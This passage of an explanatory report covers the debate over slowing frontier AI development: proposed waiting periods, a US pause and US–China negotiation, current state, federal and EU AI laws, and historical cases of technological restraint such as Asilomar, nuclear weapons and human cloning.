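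The AI Futures Project supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks they would gain too little time. Lifland's median estimate is that the 60 to 90 day wait would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's 14-day rule, if companies followed it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates come from the group's own model, and Lifland says they are highly uncertain.

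The deeper disagreement is about how long alignment research will take. Amodei thinks that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, but Amodei estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. A country that develops AI at half speed for two years loses one year to a rival at full speed, which is enough to use up a 12-month lead. If alignment needs six years at half speed, the country loses three years. Amodei hopes to avoid this partly by maintaining controls on exports to China.

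The AI Futures Project therefore argues that making the risk very small probably requires an international deal. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China proved determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The group would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than base rules on how safe a model seems, because judgements about safety are so open to dispute.

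Amodei rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Part of the dispute is over how the Chinese government would respond to a pause, which nobody has tested. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down.

### What has become law

At the start of December 2026, no law in force required a waiting period or capped capability. Lotz observes that states have led AI regulation in the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawfare reports that both laws apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, although startups dispute that this threshold spares them the burden.

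The federal government had passed nothing comparable. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, which went beyond a Trump executive order, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. That month, Trump said of proposals to slow down that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to Freedom Bunker.

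The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law, requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. But in July the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Older technologies that people held back

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace responds to the view that AI can't be slowed down by listing technologies that people have restrained, including human cloning, human genetic modification, nuclear power, geoengineering and several kinds of weapon. She finds human genetic modification especially striking because it could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue it, even without an explicit agreement. A Chinese court sent a Chinese scientist to prison after he edited the genes of babies.

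Her examples differ in what people held back:

- Biologists postponed. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety rules and resumed the work. Within a few years companies were using the technique to make human insulin.
- Governments restricted access to nuclear weapons. Many countries that could have built them did not, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. But the weapons already existed, and nine countries have them today.
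- Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although scientists have been able to clone mammals since Dolly the sheep in 1996.

The restraint on human cloning shows that people don't always build whatever they can, contrary to what the fatalists believe. It is weaker evidence against the incentive argument, because few people would pay for a cloned child and a country gains almost nothing by producing one. Cloning therefore fails the argument's fourth premise, that building benefits the builder, so it can't show what people do when they have both strong incentives to build and strong moral objections. The biologists who abandoned mirror bacteria were not giving up much income either.

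Grace's medical examples look like harder cases. She reports that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year. A single regulator held back work of enormous value to humanity. However, most of those deaths occur in poor countries, so companies had less money at stake than the death toll suggests. Nuclear power had a large market, but some countries still gave it up. Austria finished a nuclear power station in the 1970s and, after a referendum, never switched it on. Other countries kept theirs running, and one country's refusal would likewise do little to stop AI.

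AI is much closer to nuclear technology than to cloning in its military value. It also brings in more private revenue than any weapon does. A company can earn that money long before its systems become dangerous, so investors, employees and customers come to depend on the next model. No technology that people have held back from building had an industry already earning money from it.

Secrecy makes restraint harder still. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. AI is easier to police in one respect, because training a frontier model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are difficult to hide. Inspectors could count the chips from records and satellite images, but they would have to be inside the company to see how it used a finished model, including whether the model was already helping to design its successor.
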